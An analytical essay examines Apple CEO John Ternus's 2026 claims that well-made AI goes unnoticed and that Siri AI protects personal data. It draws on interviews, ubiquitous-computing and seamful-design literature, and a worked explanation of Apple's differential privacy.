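# John Ternus's case for AI that is private and goes unnoticed

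## Who John Ternus is and the terms of the debate

John Ternus is the chief executive of Apple. TIME's *John Ternus Is Engineering a New Era for Apple*, an interview-based profile published on 15 October 2026, drew attention to two claims that Ternus and his colleagues make about artificial intelligence. The unnoticed-AI claim is that when a company does AI well, people do not notice or think about it. The privacy claim is that Apple's AI can use personal data without Apple or its partners learning that data. Critics answer that Apple promised a far more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, in June 2024 but released it to the public only in September 2026, as a beta (an unfinished release) that relies on Google's Gemini models.

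### Career and succession

Ternus has spent almost his whole working life at Apple, nearly all of it on hardware. He graduated from the University of Pennsylvania in 1997 with a degree in mechanical engineering. His senior project there was a mechanical feeding arm that quadriplegic people could steer with their heads (Chan, 2026, *John Ternus, the man stepping into Tim Cook and Steve Jobs’ shoes*). He then worked for four years at Virtual Research Systems, a small maker of virtual reality headsets, before joining Apple's product design team in July 2001.

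Ternus became a vice president of hardware engineering in 2013, in charge of the iPad, the Mac and AirPods. He took over iPhone hardware in 2020, joined the executive team as head of hardware engineering in 2021 and added the Apple Watch to his responsibilities in late 2022. The Next Web's *John Ternus built Apple’s hardware for 24 years* estimates that by the time Apple named him as its next chief executive, he controlled the development of products that brought in roughly 80% of its revenue. According to the same profile, the main complaint against him is that he has improved existing lines very well but has never led the effort to bring a new kind of product to market.

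He is also used to Apple arriving late. Schwarzenbach (2026) reports in *Interview mit der TIME* that Ternus and five other engineers filed a first patent application for folding electronic devices in 2011. Apple's first folding phone, the iPhone Duo, went on sale in October 2026, nearly a decade after competitors' first ones. The parallel with Siri is weak, because Apple kept quiet about a folding phone until it had one to sell but advertised the new Siri two years early.

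Apple announced on 20 April 2026 that Tim Cook, its chief executive since 2011, would hand over to Ternus on 1 September. After the handover, Cook became executive chairman of the board, a role that includes dealing with policymakers around the world. Ternus joined the board on the day he took over. His old duties went to Johny Srouji, who had led the group that designs Apple's chips. Constellation Research's *Apple names John Ternus CEO, Cook to Executive Chairman* (2026) gives Srouji's new title as chief hardware officer.

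The choice probably surprised few people, since Fortune (2025) was already discussing Ternus as the successor the previous October and saw the choice as a sign that Apple prefers to promote from within. The date was less expected, and Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities, had thought Cook would stay another year (DW, *Apple switches CEO*, 2026). Ternus presents the change as continuity. According to iTouch.hu's *Az Apple új vezérigazgatója bízik a Siri jövőjében* (2026), a Hungarian summary of his interview with Wired, he relies on colleagues inside Apple and does not look to other business leaders or management books for ideas. He also inherited the privacy claim from Cook, whom Apple's announcement of the succession credits with long advocating privacy as a fundamental human right.

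Little of Apple's AI record before September 2026 belongs to Ternus. Other executives were responsible for Siri and the models behind it, and Craig Federighi ran software. The best-known software decision credited to Ternus is giving the iPad its own operating system, which he had to persuade Federighi to do, according to The Next Web, citing Bloomberg.

Ternus did control the hardware that AI runs on. He championed the move from Intel's processors to Apple's own chips, which now do the computing whenever a model runs on an iPhone or a Mac. In late 2025 he also took over the design teams, though as "executive sponsor" and without the title of chief design officer that Jony Ive, the designer of the iPhone, had held. By April 2026, DW reports, again from Bloomberg, he had reorganised his hardware division around a new AI platform that helps engineers develop products and improve their quality.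 Customers never see that platform. He was also overseeing planned devices that would rely heavily on AI, including glasses, a camera pendant and a tabletop robot.

So it would be unfair to blame him personally for the broken promise of 2024, although he sat on the executive team of the company that made it. The rebuilt assistant, which Apple calls Siri AI, came out on 14 September 2026, two weeks into his tenure. He can hardly take much credit for that release either, but he is responsible for what happens to the assistant from here.

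### What Siri does and what a language model adds

Siri has been part of the iPhone since 2011. A user speaks or types a request, and Siri answers or carries it out. For most of that time, software turned the speech into text, sorted the text into one of a fixed set of request types (set an alarm, send a message, play a song), picked out details such as a time or a name, and ran the routine programmers had written for that type. When a request fitted none of the types, Siri showed a list of web pages or said it couldn't help.

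A large language model works differently. It is a program that predicts text. It takes in a passage as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | all the tokens so far)

The software builds an answer one token at a time by picking a likely token, adding it to the end of the passage and running the calculation again. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts tokens across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the tokens that actually came next would have scored higher. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers then teaches the model to follow instructions.

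Language models greatly improve an assistant because they can handle phrasings and combinations of requests that no programmer foresaw. They also introduce a new kind of error. Users of the old Siri could usually tell whether a routine existed for their request, but a language model produces a fluent answer whether or not the answer is true. This matters to the case for unnoticed AI, because a person who does not realise that a model wrote a sentence has less reason to check it.

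Apple has marketed its AI features under the name Apple Intelligence since June 2024. They include tools for writing, summarising and editing images, and Siri AI is the most ambitious of them.

### Why the assistant needs personal data, and where the data goes

A model's parameters reflect the text it trained on, which contains nothing about what a particular user is doing on Thursday. If a user asks whether they will make dinner with Anna if their train is on time, the answer depends on a message from Anna that names the restaurant and the hour, a ticket somewhere in the user's mail, and perhaps a calendar entry. Software has to find those items and copy the relevant parts into the model's input before the model replies. Apple calls this material personal context. Apple (2026) advertised the iPhone Duo, announced in September, as bringing AI together with "a user's personal context".

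An assistant can explain photosynthesis without personal context, but it needs that context to help in ways a general chatbot cannot. This means it must read some of the most private things a person owns, and copies of them have to go wherever the model runs.

An on-device model runs on the phone or computer itself, so the request and Anna's message can stay there. But the model has to fit in the device's memory. A model with N parameters, each stored in b bits, takes up N × b ÷ 8 bytes. Three billion parameters at four bits each need 1.5 gigabytes, which a recent phone can hold. A trillion parameters at the same precision need 500 gigabytes, about forty times the 12 gigabytes of working memory in a top-end phone. Heat and battery life also set limits. Memory is getting more expensive too. On Apple's earnings call in November, Ternus told investors that the company expected "even higher memory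 costs" in the last quarter of 2026 (Snell, 2026, *He admit it!*).

The alternative is a server, a computer in a data centre that receives the request over the internet, runs a much bigger model and sends back the result. Encryption protects the request on the way, but an ordinary server has to decrypt it before a model can process it. Whoever operates the server could then read the text, store it, lose it to a thief or receive a court order for it. Most AI services address this with a published policy on what they keep and who may look at it. Apple says it designed Private Cloud Compute, its server system for requests too demanding for the device, so that Apple itself cannot read or keep what passes through, and the privacy claim depends on whether that design works.

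It also depends on how good an assistant people expect. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Frontier models run in data centres, and only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anyone who wants answers of that quality on a phone has to send data off the phone. Apple also had no frontier model of its own, and early in 2026 it turned to Google. Ben Wood, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, told Chan that a "big strategic question" was how far Apple would build its own AI platform and how far it would rely on other companies.

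The stakes are higher still with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by acting in apps or on websites for the user. The software gives a model a goal and a list of actions it may take. The model selects one, the software performs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished. To book a table, an agent might read the calendar, open a restaurant's website, fill in a form and write to the other guest. If it misreads the date, it may pay a deposit for the wrong evening, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer, which the user may catch.

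Apple has deliberately been slow to add agent features to Siri AI. According to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026), Ternus wants to offer them, but only once Apple can be sure that users understand the risks. That seems sensible, but it fits poorly with his case for AI that goes unnoticed, because it is hard for users to understand the risks of something they are not supposed to think about.

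### How Apple earns its money

Apple mostly sells devices. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $479 billion for the fiscal year ending 26 September 2026, its highest ever. Evans (2026), in *Apple Q4 financials*, attributes $254.1 billion of that to the iPhone, a little over half.

| July to September 2026 | Revenue | Share of total | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $57.6 billion | 50% | +17% |
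| Services | $31.6 billion | 28% | +10% |
| Mac | $10.8 billion | 9% | +24% |
| Wearables, home and accessories | $8.3 billion | 7% | −8% |
| iPad | $6.2 billion | 5% | −10% |

Apple's Services business covers App Store commissions, online storage, music, television, payments and some advertising. Most of it depends on people already owning an Apple device.

OpenAI charges a monthly fee for the better versions of its chatbot, ChatGPT, and people pay it only if they know they are using the product and think it is worth the money. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which brings in more the longer people look and the more the seller knows about them. Apple gets most of its money from selling phones. It can still profit if AI makes the phone a little better and nobody notices why, and it gives up little advertising income if it never sees a user's messages. Both of Ternus's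 claims therefore suit Apple's business very well, and Apple gives up less by making them than Google or OpenAI would, though this is not evidence against the claims.

The gap in spending is just as wide. Microsoft and Google are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, according to Inside Retail. Apple's research and development budget for everything it makes was $45.8 billion in fiscal 2026, up 32% from the year before. Evans quotes the analyst Neil Cybart, who calculates that Apple's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was $136 billion that year, more than that of Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon combined.

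Apple even earns money from its rivals' assistants. Herrera (2026), in *Can Apple's incoming CEO bring back the product design mojo*, puts the App Store fees that AI companies have paid Apple at close to a billion dollars. These fees help explain Ternus's calm in the TIME profile, where he argued that if other companies build a super-intelligence, people will still want to talk to it on Apple devices (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Here's to the Normal Ones*).

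But the contrast with companies that sell AI is already less clear. Apple now gives subscribers to iCloud+, its paid storage plan, a larger daily allowance of the Apple Intelligence features that run on servers. Snell sees this as a plan to raise services revenue with AI, and no other explanation seems likely. People also notice a daily allowance, at least when they use it up.

Server-based AI also costs Apple money each time somebody uses it, while a feature that runs on the phone does not. Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, said on the November earnings call that Apple will count the cloud costs of Siri AI as a cost of its services business. It will also book part of each device's price as revenue gradually over the device's life, as it already does for Maps and the older Siri. In effect, the buyer of a phone pays in advance for several years of Siri AI, and Apple keeps more of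 that money if the buyer makes few requests or the phone can handle them alone.

Apple forecasts a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells) of 45 to 46% for the quarter to December, down from 47.9%. Snell attributes the drop entirely to memory prices. Evans also lists the cost of rolling out Siri AI, and Parekh's statement that the new costs will affect the margin supports him. Neither writer says how much of the fall is due to AI.

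Apple said in its November results that its number of active devices was at a record high, but gave no total. AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience* (2026) reports that Ternus confirmed a total above 2.5 billion on a call the same day, the figure Apple had used in April. Ives told CNBC that investors would judge Apple on how it uses AI to make money from those devices. Many of them are too old to run Apple Intelligence, so the audience for Siri AI is much smaller.

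## What Ternus and Joswiak said about AI in 2026

Ternus and Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, explained Apple's approach to AI in interviews between March and November 2026. The TIME interview was the most prominent, but the claim that people do not notice good AI comes from the others.

### The TIME interview

Andrew R. Chow interviewed Ternus for TIME's issue on the best inventions of 2026. Quintet (2026) reported in *Apple CEO John Ternus Calls Rival Foldable Phones ‘Cheap and Crappy’* that the issue would reach shops on 26 October. The iPhone Duo, which prompted the interview, was one of 300 inventions on the magazine's annual list and appeared on the cover with Ternus. Apple began taking orders for the phone the day after the article went online.

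Much of the article is therefore about hardware. The remark that made headlines was that competitors' earlier folding phones felt "kind of cheap and crappy". iMagazine's *John Ternus na okładce magazynu TIME* (2026), a detailed Polish report of the interview, also retells a story from Richard Dinh, Apple's vice president for product design. Dinh asked Ternus whether the team should settle for a screen surface like the ones competitors used, which Dinh thought flawed but possibly good enough. Ternus answered that he would know when it was right, and the team developed its own polymer surface. Ternus brings the same habits to AI, which he mostly discusses as a way to make a phone better.

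He does not expect AI to make phones unnecessary. He said at Apple's Fifth Avenue store in New York that people will still need physical objects to talk to each other, take pictures and look at photographs of the people they love (Notarianni, 2026, *John Ternus e l'iPhone Duo sulla copertina e nell'intervista di TIME*). Similarly, he said that people would want to reach even a super-intelligence through Apple devices.

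Chow also asked about Siri AI's reliance on Google's Gemini models. Ternus replied that Apple makes the parts of a product where it can offer something truly different, rather than aiming to make every part itself. He said it tries to put all its energy into the few things that matter most. Notarianni points out that this departs from an idea people often associate with Steve Jobs, that Apple should control every essential component.

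The answer is reasonable up to a point. Apple buys memory and screens from other companies, and few customers mind. But Ternus also championed replacing Intel's processors with Apple's own, so he clearly thinks some parts are too important to leave to a supplier. The language model is not one of them by his own rule, at least for now. Apple was still training its own models, so it probably made that choice because they were not good enough. Chow notes that they are far from the best, and that this could leave Apple behind if super-intelligent AI transforms society.

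Ternus thinks Apple's advantage is its access to the user's data. He told Chow that a person's whole life is on their phone, so Siri AI can draw on it in a way no other assistant can. Notarianni gives two examples of what the assistant can do with the user's consent, which are finding a flight confirmation in old mail and collecting the information someone needs before an appointment. Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT* took the interview to mean that Siri's biggest advantage is something other than intelligence, which is a fair reading.

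"No other assistant" is too strong, though. Many iPhone owners keep their mail, calendar and photographs with Google, which also makes Android, the operating system on most of the world's other phones. Google can make nearly the same argument, with models it built itself. Ternus's argument is stronger against OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't make a phone and must ask users to connect their accounts one at a time.

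When Chow asked Joswiak about OpenAI's plans to make hardware, he answered, "We don't feel threatened" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple SVP Greg Joswiak*). His reason was that Apple can combine hardware, software and services into a better experience than anyone else can. Ternus had made a similar point to TechRadar in September, when he said he loves an experience that is "bigger than the sum of its parts".

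Joswiak then said that Apple aims to make AI better for ordinary people. He said it does not make products for devotees of AI who are chasing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, though it likes them and they are welcome to buy an iPhone. The article sets this modest, personal and private AI against both a populist backlash to the technology and AI built to dazzle Silicon Valley's "lunatic fringe". AppleInsider's *Joswiak* (2026) mentions the chatbots Claude and Grok as tools that this fringe praises. AppleInsider may have added those names itself, since iMagazine notes that Joswiak did not explain whom he meant.

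The line misdescribes the competition, because Apple is competing for the same customers as ChatGPT. Most people who use ChatGPT are ordinary people too, and they use it for letters, homework and recipes.

### The unnoticed-AI claim from March to November

Seven months before he spoke to TIME, while he was still head of hardware engineering, Ternus gave an interview to the American broadcaster ABC for the launch of the MacBook Neo, a low-priced laptop. ABC asked him about Apple's lag in AI. According to heise's *Apple's hardware chief on CEO speculation*, he said that Apple Intelligence would grow and make things "better and easier". Ideally, he said, people would not notice the AI or have to think about it. They would have a new feature and use it more and more because they liked it. Neither iMagazine nor Notarianni quotes him telling TIME that people do not notice good AI.

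In English, the key sentence is "If we're doing it right, people won't necessarily even notice or think about it." The Next Web credits it to an April interview with Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site. That attribution is probably a mistake, because heise reported the same thought from the ABC interview, and in both versions Ternus first predicts what will become of Apple Intelligence. But he may have said it twice, since he often repeats himself in these interviews.

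The remarks Ternus certainly made to Tom's Guide were a little different. Mark Spoonauer, the site's editor, interviewed him and Joswiak together for Apple's 50th anniversary. A transcript of Tom's Guide's *MacBook Neo is Just the Beginning* (2026) dates the conversation to 15 April, five days before Apple named Ternus as its next chief executive. Spoonauer asked whether Apple's view of what people want from AI had changed since ChatGPT appeared. Ternus said that Apple never thinks about shipping a technology, only about using technology to make good products, features and experiences. His example, in Tom's Guide's *I interviewed John Ternus right before he was named Apple’s next CEO*, was live translation on AirPods, which plays a translation of another person's speech in the wearer's ear.

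Joswiak went further in the same conversation, saying users do not even need to know a feature uses AI. 9to5Mac's *John Ternus on AI said exactly what I wanted to hear* expressed relief. Its writer had worried that Apple would push AI into everything to repair its reputation, and thought the first release of Apple Intelligence in 2024 was a bit like that.

Ternus told Steven Levy of Wired nearly the same thing that spring. He said Apple wants to ship good products, "and we don't want our customers to think about" the technology that makes them possible. He called AI "an immense kind of inflection point", but one of many that Apple had come through. Levy published the remarks in April under a headline calling for Apple's next chief executive to launch "a killer AI product". He argued that by 2030 people would tell an AI agent to get them home without opening an app.

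John Gruber defended Ternus the following month in *AI Is Technology, Not a Product* (2026), published on his blog, Daring Fireball. He wrote that the iPod was about music, not MP3 files or small hard drives. He also compared AI to wireless networking, which was once in none of Apple's products and is now in all of them, though Apple never needed a killer wireless product.

The comparison to Wi-Fi explains Ternus's position better than his own remarks do, but it has a weak point. People could stop thinking about Wi-Fi because it became reliable and because they noticed at once when it failed. A language model can fail while appearing to work, so people still have reason to pay attention to it.

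Levy interviewed Ternus again in late October, after a launch event for new MacBook Pros in Los Angeles, and Blake (2026) reported on the interview on 1 November in *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI*. Ternus accepted neither the view that Apple was hopelessly behind on Siri nor the view that it was clever to stay out of the expensive race to build frontier models. "Everyone has an opinion. I really like where we're at," he said. He said that Apple did not want to ship "AI for AI's sake", and that when it did the job well, "people won't have to think about whether it was AI" or ordinary software that produced the result, because what mattered was whether they loved it.

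The November wording is milder than the March version and easier to defend, because people who don't *have to think* about AI may still be able to find out what it did, while they can't question it if they never *notice* it. I would not give the difference much weight, since Ternus was talking off the cuff both times and even the March sentence was qualified with "necessarily".

### The September keynote and the privacy claim

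Ternus made the privacy claim most fully on 9 September, when he opened Apple's autumn launch event, his first as chief executive. *This is Apple CEO, John Ternus’ manifesto* (Evans, 2026) transcribes the speech. Ternus argued that AI becomes more useful when it brings a person's life together with the apps and services they use every day, so the device at the centre becomes more important. He called that device an "intelligent personal hub", a phrase that *Inside John Ternus' first Apple launch event as CEO* (Fox Business, 2026) puts at the top of its report.

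He then asked the audience to imagine designing this kind of help from scratch, and his answer was the iPhone. He said the device should always be with its owner and be usable without much learning. It would need a processor that can run capable on-device models, a network connection to reach stronger ones in the cloud, a large display, good cameras and microphones, and a battery that lasts all day.

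Anyone can reach that answer by listing an iPhone's parts. The large display is the doubtful one, because an assistant that mostly talks may not need it. Apple is planning glasses and a camera pendant, so it can't be certain that every useful AI device has a big screen, although such devices might well depend on a phone in the owner's pocket.

Ternus then turned to the data that makes the hub useful, which he called "the most private details of your daily life". He said other companies move this data to their servers and ask people to trust them, but "trust only goes so far when your data is no longer yours to control". Apple Intelligence therefore runs on the device whenever it can. For more demanding requests, Private Cloud Compute "extends that same level of privacy protection", so that nobody, including Apple, can access the data.

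"Same level" needs qualifying because data sent to Private Cloud Compute leaves the phone. The protection there may be very good, but unless outsiders can check it, users have to trust Apple's account, and Ternus had just explained why trust is not enough. He also left out Google's part in Siri AI.

Gizmodo's *Apple’s Biggest AI Advantage* praised the event because nobody on stage said that AI would revolutionise everything or kill everyone. That description is mostly right, though Ternus did promise "a future filled with enormous discovery and transformation".

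Later that month, Ternus said, "Siri AI is not designed to be your friend, right?" Blake (2026) reported the remark on 22 September in *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is ‘Not Designed to Be Your Friend’*. Ternus called Siri AI an assistant and said it will "kind of resist" attempts to form a relationship with it. The remark probably comes from Ternus's long conversation with Mouloud Achour of Clique TV, which Christoffel (2026) had written up the day before in *John Ternus talks CEO offer, AI potential, more in new interview*. Lilian Rincon, who is in charge of Apple's AI products, also told TIME that Apple built Siri as a tool and avoided turning it into a virtual companion.

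### The argument in steps

Neither man laid out the whole case in one place. Put together, their statements make roughly this argument:

1. People care about what a product does for them and have little interest in the technology inside it. Ternus said versions of this to ABC, Tom's Guide and Wired.
2. AI helps a person more when it can draw on that person's own data. This was the main idea of the September keynote.
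3. That data is already on the person's phone, as Ternus told TIME.
4. People should not have to give up control of their data to get this help. With on-device models and Private Cloud Compute, according to the keynote, they don't have to.
5. Apple can combine hardware, software and services better than its competitors, even when it buys in a part such as the language model. Joswiak and Ternus each told TIME half of this.
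6. Therefore Apple can give ordinary people the most useful AI without building the best model, and when it does this well, they will not notice the AI.

The weakest step in the argument is from having the data to giving the most useful help. Picking the right message out of thousands and connecting it with a calendar entry takes a good model. iPhones already held people's personal data in 2024, yet Apple could not deliver the Siri it had advertised. So the data can make up for a somewhat weaker model, but evidently not for a poor one. Apple's decision to turn to Google for a model suggests it reached the same conclusion.

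The end of the conclusion, that people will not notice the AI, does not follow from anything about personal data or privacy. It rests entirely on the much weaker claim that people have little interest in the technology. People can notice a technology without being interested in how it works, as most drivers do when they brake.

### Three meanings of "unnoticed"

Part of the trouble is that Ternus and Joswiak use similar phrases for different things. "Unnoticed" AI could mean any of the following:

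- **No label.** Apple sells a feature by what it does and does not advertise it as AI.
- **No effort.** The user gets the result without writing careful instructions, supplying background or learning a new tool.
- **No awareness.** AI has done something, and the user does not know that it has.

| Statement | Interview or event | Meaning it supports |
|---|---|---|
| People won't notice or think about the AI | ABC, March | No awareness |
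| People will just have a new feature that they like | ABC, March | No label |
| Apple never thinks about shipping a technology | Tom's Guide, April | No label |
| Users need not know that a feature uses AI (Joswiak) | Tom's Guide, April | No label, and it permits no awareness |
| Customers should not think about the underlying technology | Wired, April | No label |
| The ideal device is very easy to use | Keynote, September | No effort |
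| Siri AI is not designed to be a friend | Interview, September | None of them |
| The user's whole life is on the phone | TIME, October | No effort |
| People won't have to think about whether it was AI | Wired, November | No label, and it permits no awareness |

Most of the statements are about labels. This is the easiest sense of "unnoticed" AI to accept, but Apple sells its AI features under the brand Apple Intelligence and put the letters "AI" in the name of its new assistant. 9to5Mac remarked that nobody outside Wall Street cares how many features carry an AI label, which may explain why Apple uses one. Investors have spent years asking Apple where its AI is, and they can't see it in unlabeled features.

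The personal-data argument is about saving effort. Someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a trip has to find the booking and paste it in, while Siri AI is supposed to find it on its own. This is a real benefit that reviewers can test, but even Apple's defenders see a limit to it. Levy imagined an agent that works out where people need to go and has a car waiting before they ask. Gruber, who agreed with Ternus about nearly everything else, wondered whether he would find that creepy and doubted that the agent's requests would always be right. People seem to want AI to save them work without taking away their chance to decide, and Ternus's wish to hold back agents until users understand the risks is consistent with that.

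Only the ABC remark clearly describes AI that people are not aware of. Spam filters are a familiar example of such AI. They are very useful, but when a filter hides a job offer, the recipient doesn't know to look for it. The same problem arises when a reader doesn't know that a model wrote a sentence.

Ternus's own example does not go this far, because someone who hears a translation through AirPods knows that software is translating and can ask the other person to repeat a sentence that makes no sense. The wearer would still know that software was translating if Apple dropped the AI label and made the feature almost effortless to use.

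People also notice when they are using Siri AI, because they call it by name, wait for a reply, and have to agree before it can read their mail. An assistant that discourages users from treating it as a friend also has to be plain about being a machine. For Apple's most important AI product, then, the fair test of the unnoticed-AI claim is how little effort it takes to use, such as whether people get the right flight number the first time they ask and don't have to search their mail to check it.

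## Earlier ideas of technology that goes unnoticed, and Apple's privacy record to 2023

The idea behind Ternus's remark that people need not notice good AI dates back to at least 1991, when Mark Weiser argued in *The Computer for the 21st Century* that the most profound technologies "are those that disappear". Weiser's group at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, was developing what he called ubiquitous computing, in which every room would have hundreds of small, networked computers that people would use without thinking about them.

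Weiser's first example was writing. People take in the words on a street sign without being conscious of reading, because they learned to read long ago. Another was the electric motor. Early factories drove dozens of machines from one engine through shafts and pulleys. When motors became small and cheap, manufacturers put one in each tool and later many in a single machine. Weiser counted 22 motors in the shop manual of a typical car. A driver who paid close attention might notice one starting, but would gain nothing by it.

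The two examples differ in why people stop noticing them. Readers stop noticing writing because they have mastered it, and they can reread a sign that seems wrong. Drivers can ignore the wiper motor without ever mastering it because it does one simple job and, as with Wi-Fi, they notice at once when it fails. Most of the devices Weiser imagined were like the motor. One was an alarm clock that offers its owner coffee and recognises only "yes" and "no". He wrote that his automatic doors and diaries needed no revolution in artificial intelligence.

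Weiser also warned that a single rogue "tab", a computer the size of a sticky note, could record everything that happened in a room. He proposed building cryptography into such systems from the start. The case for unnoticed technology was therefore already tied to the case for privacy in 1991, because people can't guard against a microphone they have forgotten about.

Five years later, Weiser and Brown (1996) made the idea more precise in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, calling a technology calm if it moves easily between the edge and the centre of a person's attention. Drivers don't listen to the engine, but they notice an odd noise at once and can act on it. Their favourite example was the artist Natalie Jeremijenko's Dangling String, eight feet of plastic hanging from a small motor wired to an office network. Data on the cable made the motor twitch, so the string whirled when the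 network was busy, and people nearby could tell why their browser was slow. By this standard, a feature may stay in the background as long as it gives some sign when something is wrong.

Donald Norman, a psychologist and former Apple executive (as Edward Tenner noted in a review), reached a similar view through his irritation with personal computers. In *What's Wrong with the PC?*, a chapter of his book *The Invisible Computer*, Norman (1998) wrote that computers should be "invisible, automatic, and useful". His model was the chip that estimates how far a car can go on its remaining fuel. Drivers never see the chip, but they see its estimate on every trip and soon learn how far to trust it.

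Norman might not have considered an AI assistant on a phone to be what he had in mind. He blamed the computer's complexity on the attempt to make one device do everything for everyone, and thought that an attractive screen only sugarcoated the problem. He wanted separate appliances, each built for one task, but people have clearly preferred a single phone. His explanation of the problem holds up better than his solution, because an assistant that operates a complicated phone for its owner hides the complexity without removing it.

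### The reply from seamful design

Many companies and researchers took "invisible" to mean "seamless". In 2003, Chalmers and MacColl pointed out in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* that Weiser himself had called seamlessness misguided and wanted systems with "beautiful seams". A seam is a place where the parts of a system meet or where its limits show. The signal bars on a phone reveal a seam, and a caller can use them to find a better spot. The phone hides the switch from one mast to the next, which few callers need to know about.

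Chalmers and MacColl had made this mistake themselves. At an exhibition in Glasgow, one visitor walked around with a handheld computer while two others joined in through a web page and a virtual model of the room. Ultrasonic sensors located the walking visitor to within about half a metre half the time, but one reading in twenty was off by more than 1.8 metres. The map still showed the visitor's position as an exact point, which sometimes jumped by up to two metres, and the companions then struggled to tell what the visitor was looking at. The researchers concluded that a blurred patch might have been more useful.

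They listed four ways to present uncertain information: show only what is known to be correct, show everything as if it were correct, mark the uncertainty, or exploit it. A language model's fluent answer is usually an example of the second.

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to AI. It begins with a financial technology executive who boasts that customers "won't even have to think about it", which is almost what Ternus told ABC. The main example is a loan officer, Nadia, whose software rejects a good customer. Its developers last updated it when applicants could have up to three active loans. The rules now allow five, and this customer has four. An explanation of how the software weighed his application looks sensible to Nadia. If she knew that the software had not been updated since the rule changed, she could send the case for manual review.

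The evidence for this approach is weaker than the argument for it. Ehsan and colleagues found that a design exercise helped 43 AI practitioners and users foresee harms and trace their causes. They did not measure whether loan officers make better decisions when they can see the seams. They also cite experiments in which explanations led people to rely more on wrong AI predictions, so showing users more is not always safer.

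*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites Inman and Ribes, who argue that seamful and seamless design are not rivals, because no system reveals everything. Designers have to choose what to leave visible. For a phone assistant, the useful details to show are probably those that could change what its owner does next, such as which message an answer came from and whether any data left the phone.

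### Machine learning on the iPhone before chatbots

Apple built machine learning into the iPhone in ways users wouldn't notice for years before it had a brand for it. The oldest example is the keyboard, which estimates which letter is likely to come next and enlarges the area of the screen that counts as that letter. After "th", a tap on the border between W and E becomes an E. The keys still look the same size, so typists just seem to make fewer mistakes.

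In 2016 Apple added suggestions based on the phone owner's location, calendar and contacts. Apple (2016) said that the software that made these suggestions ran on the phone, as did the software that recognised faces, objects and scenes to sort photographs into albums.

People noticed the keyboard mainly when it got a word wrong, and they joked about it changing a common swear word to "ducking". With iOS 17 in 2023, Apple rebuilt autocorrection around a small transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. It also began briefly underlining corrected words, which people could tap to restore what they had typed. The underline is a very good seam in Chalmers and MacColl's sense, because it takes no effort to ignore and appears exactly where the software might be wrong.

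Apple hid even more of the work in its cameras. In 2019 it brought Deep Fusion to the iPhone 11, which combined nine frames into one picture. The phone took eight of them before the owner pressed the button and a ninth, with a longer exposure, at the press. A neural network then went through the frames pixel by pixel, choosing the sharpest detail and reducing grain. Apple gave owners no switch for Deep Fusion and didn't label the pictures it made, so the composite looked like a photograph of a single instant.

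Hardly anyone minded that AI went unnoticed in typing and photography, and they had little reason to. Typists know which word they meant, and photographers usually remember the scene, so both can quickly judge the result. Someone who asks an assistant about a message they haven't read can't check the answer this way. Apple's early successes are therefore good evidence for unnoticed AI where users already know what the right result looks like, but weak evidence for it elsewhere.

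### Differential privacy

To improve its keyboard, Apple needed to know what millions of people typed. In June 2016 it announced that it would learn this using differential privacy, a method of collecting statistics that adds random noise to each person's data. Craig Federighi told developers that the new iPhone software would be "meaningless if it came at the expense of your privacy" (Fortune, 2016).

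Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, a paper from December 2017, gives the definition. A phone puts a true item d, such as an emoji, through a random procedure A and sends only the output y. The procedure is ε-private if, for any two items d and d′ and every possible output y,

Pr[A(d) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(d′) = y]

No report may be more than e^ε times as likely to come from one item as from another. If ε (epsilon) is 0, the report reveals nothing about the item, and the larger epsilon is, the more the report can reveal.

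Suppose Apple wants to know how many of 10,000 people use a certain emoji. Each phone holds a yes or a no and, before sending it, flips the answer with probability 1 ÷ (e^ε + 1). If epsilon is about 1.1, that is one time in four. Say 2,000 people really use the emoji. On average 1,500 of their phones report yes, and so do 2,000 of the other 8,000 phones, which makes 3,500. Apple knows the flip rate, so it can work backwards:

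(3,500 − 0.25 × 10,000) ÷ 0.5 = 2,000

The estimate is typically off by about 90 because of chance. With 100 people, the true figure would be 20 and the typical error about 9, so the method needs many people to be accurate. A single report reveals little about the phone's owner, because fewer than half of the phones that reported yes belong to people who use the emoji.

Apple set epsilon at 4 for emoji. In the simple scheme above, that would flip only one answer in 56, and 93% of the yes reports would be true. Apple's actual method hides more. The phone marks the emoji as one position in a string of 1,024, then flips each position with a probability of about 12%, so the real mark sits among about 120 false ones. Even so, a given report can be up to 55 times as likely for one emoji as for another.

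Apple published none of these numbers at first. The blog post *What is Differential Privacy?* (2016) complained that the company was not very open about such details and expressed hope that it would share more. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, got the figures by reverse-engineering the Mac's software, changing its settings and observing what it did.

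They found that each item had a respectable epsilon of 1 or 2, but the privacy losses add up when a person sends several items. Each day the software allowed one emoji report and one search report at an epsilon of 1 each, ten links into apps at 1 each, and two new words at 2 each, for a total of 16. The allowance reset daily. Since e^16 is nearly nine million, the formal guarantee means almost nothing for anyone who sends the maximum.

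In a paper three months later, Apple published the algorithms and several values of epsilon, including one for emoji four times as high as Tang and colleagues had found on the Mac. Apple also said that its servers discard IP addresses and any link between records, so nobody there can add up one person's reports. If so, the real risk is far smaller than the figure of 16 a day suggests. But users have to take Apple's word for what its servers discard, while outsiders can check the noise because it is added on the phone or Mac.

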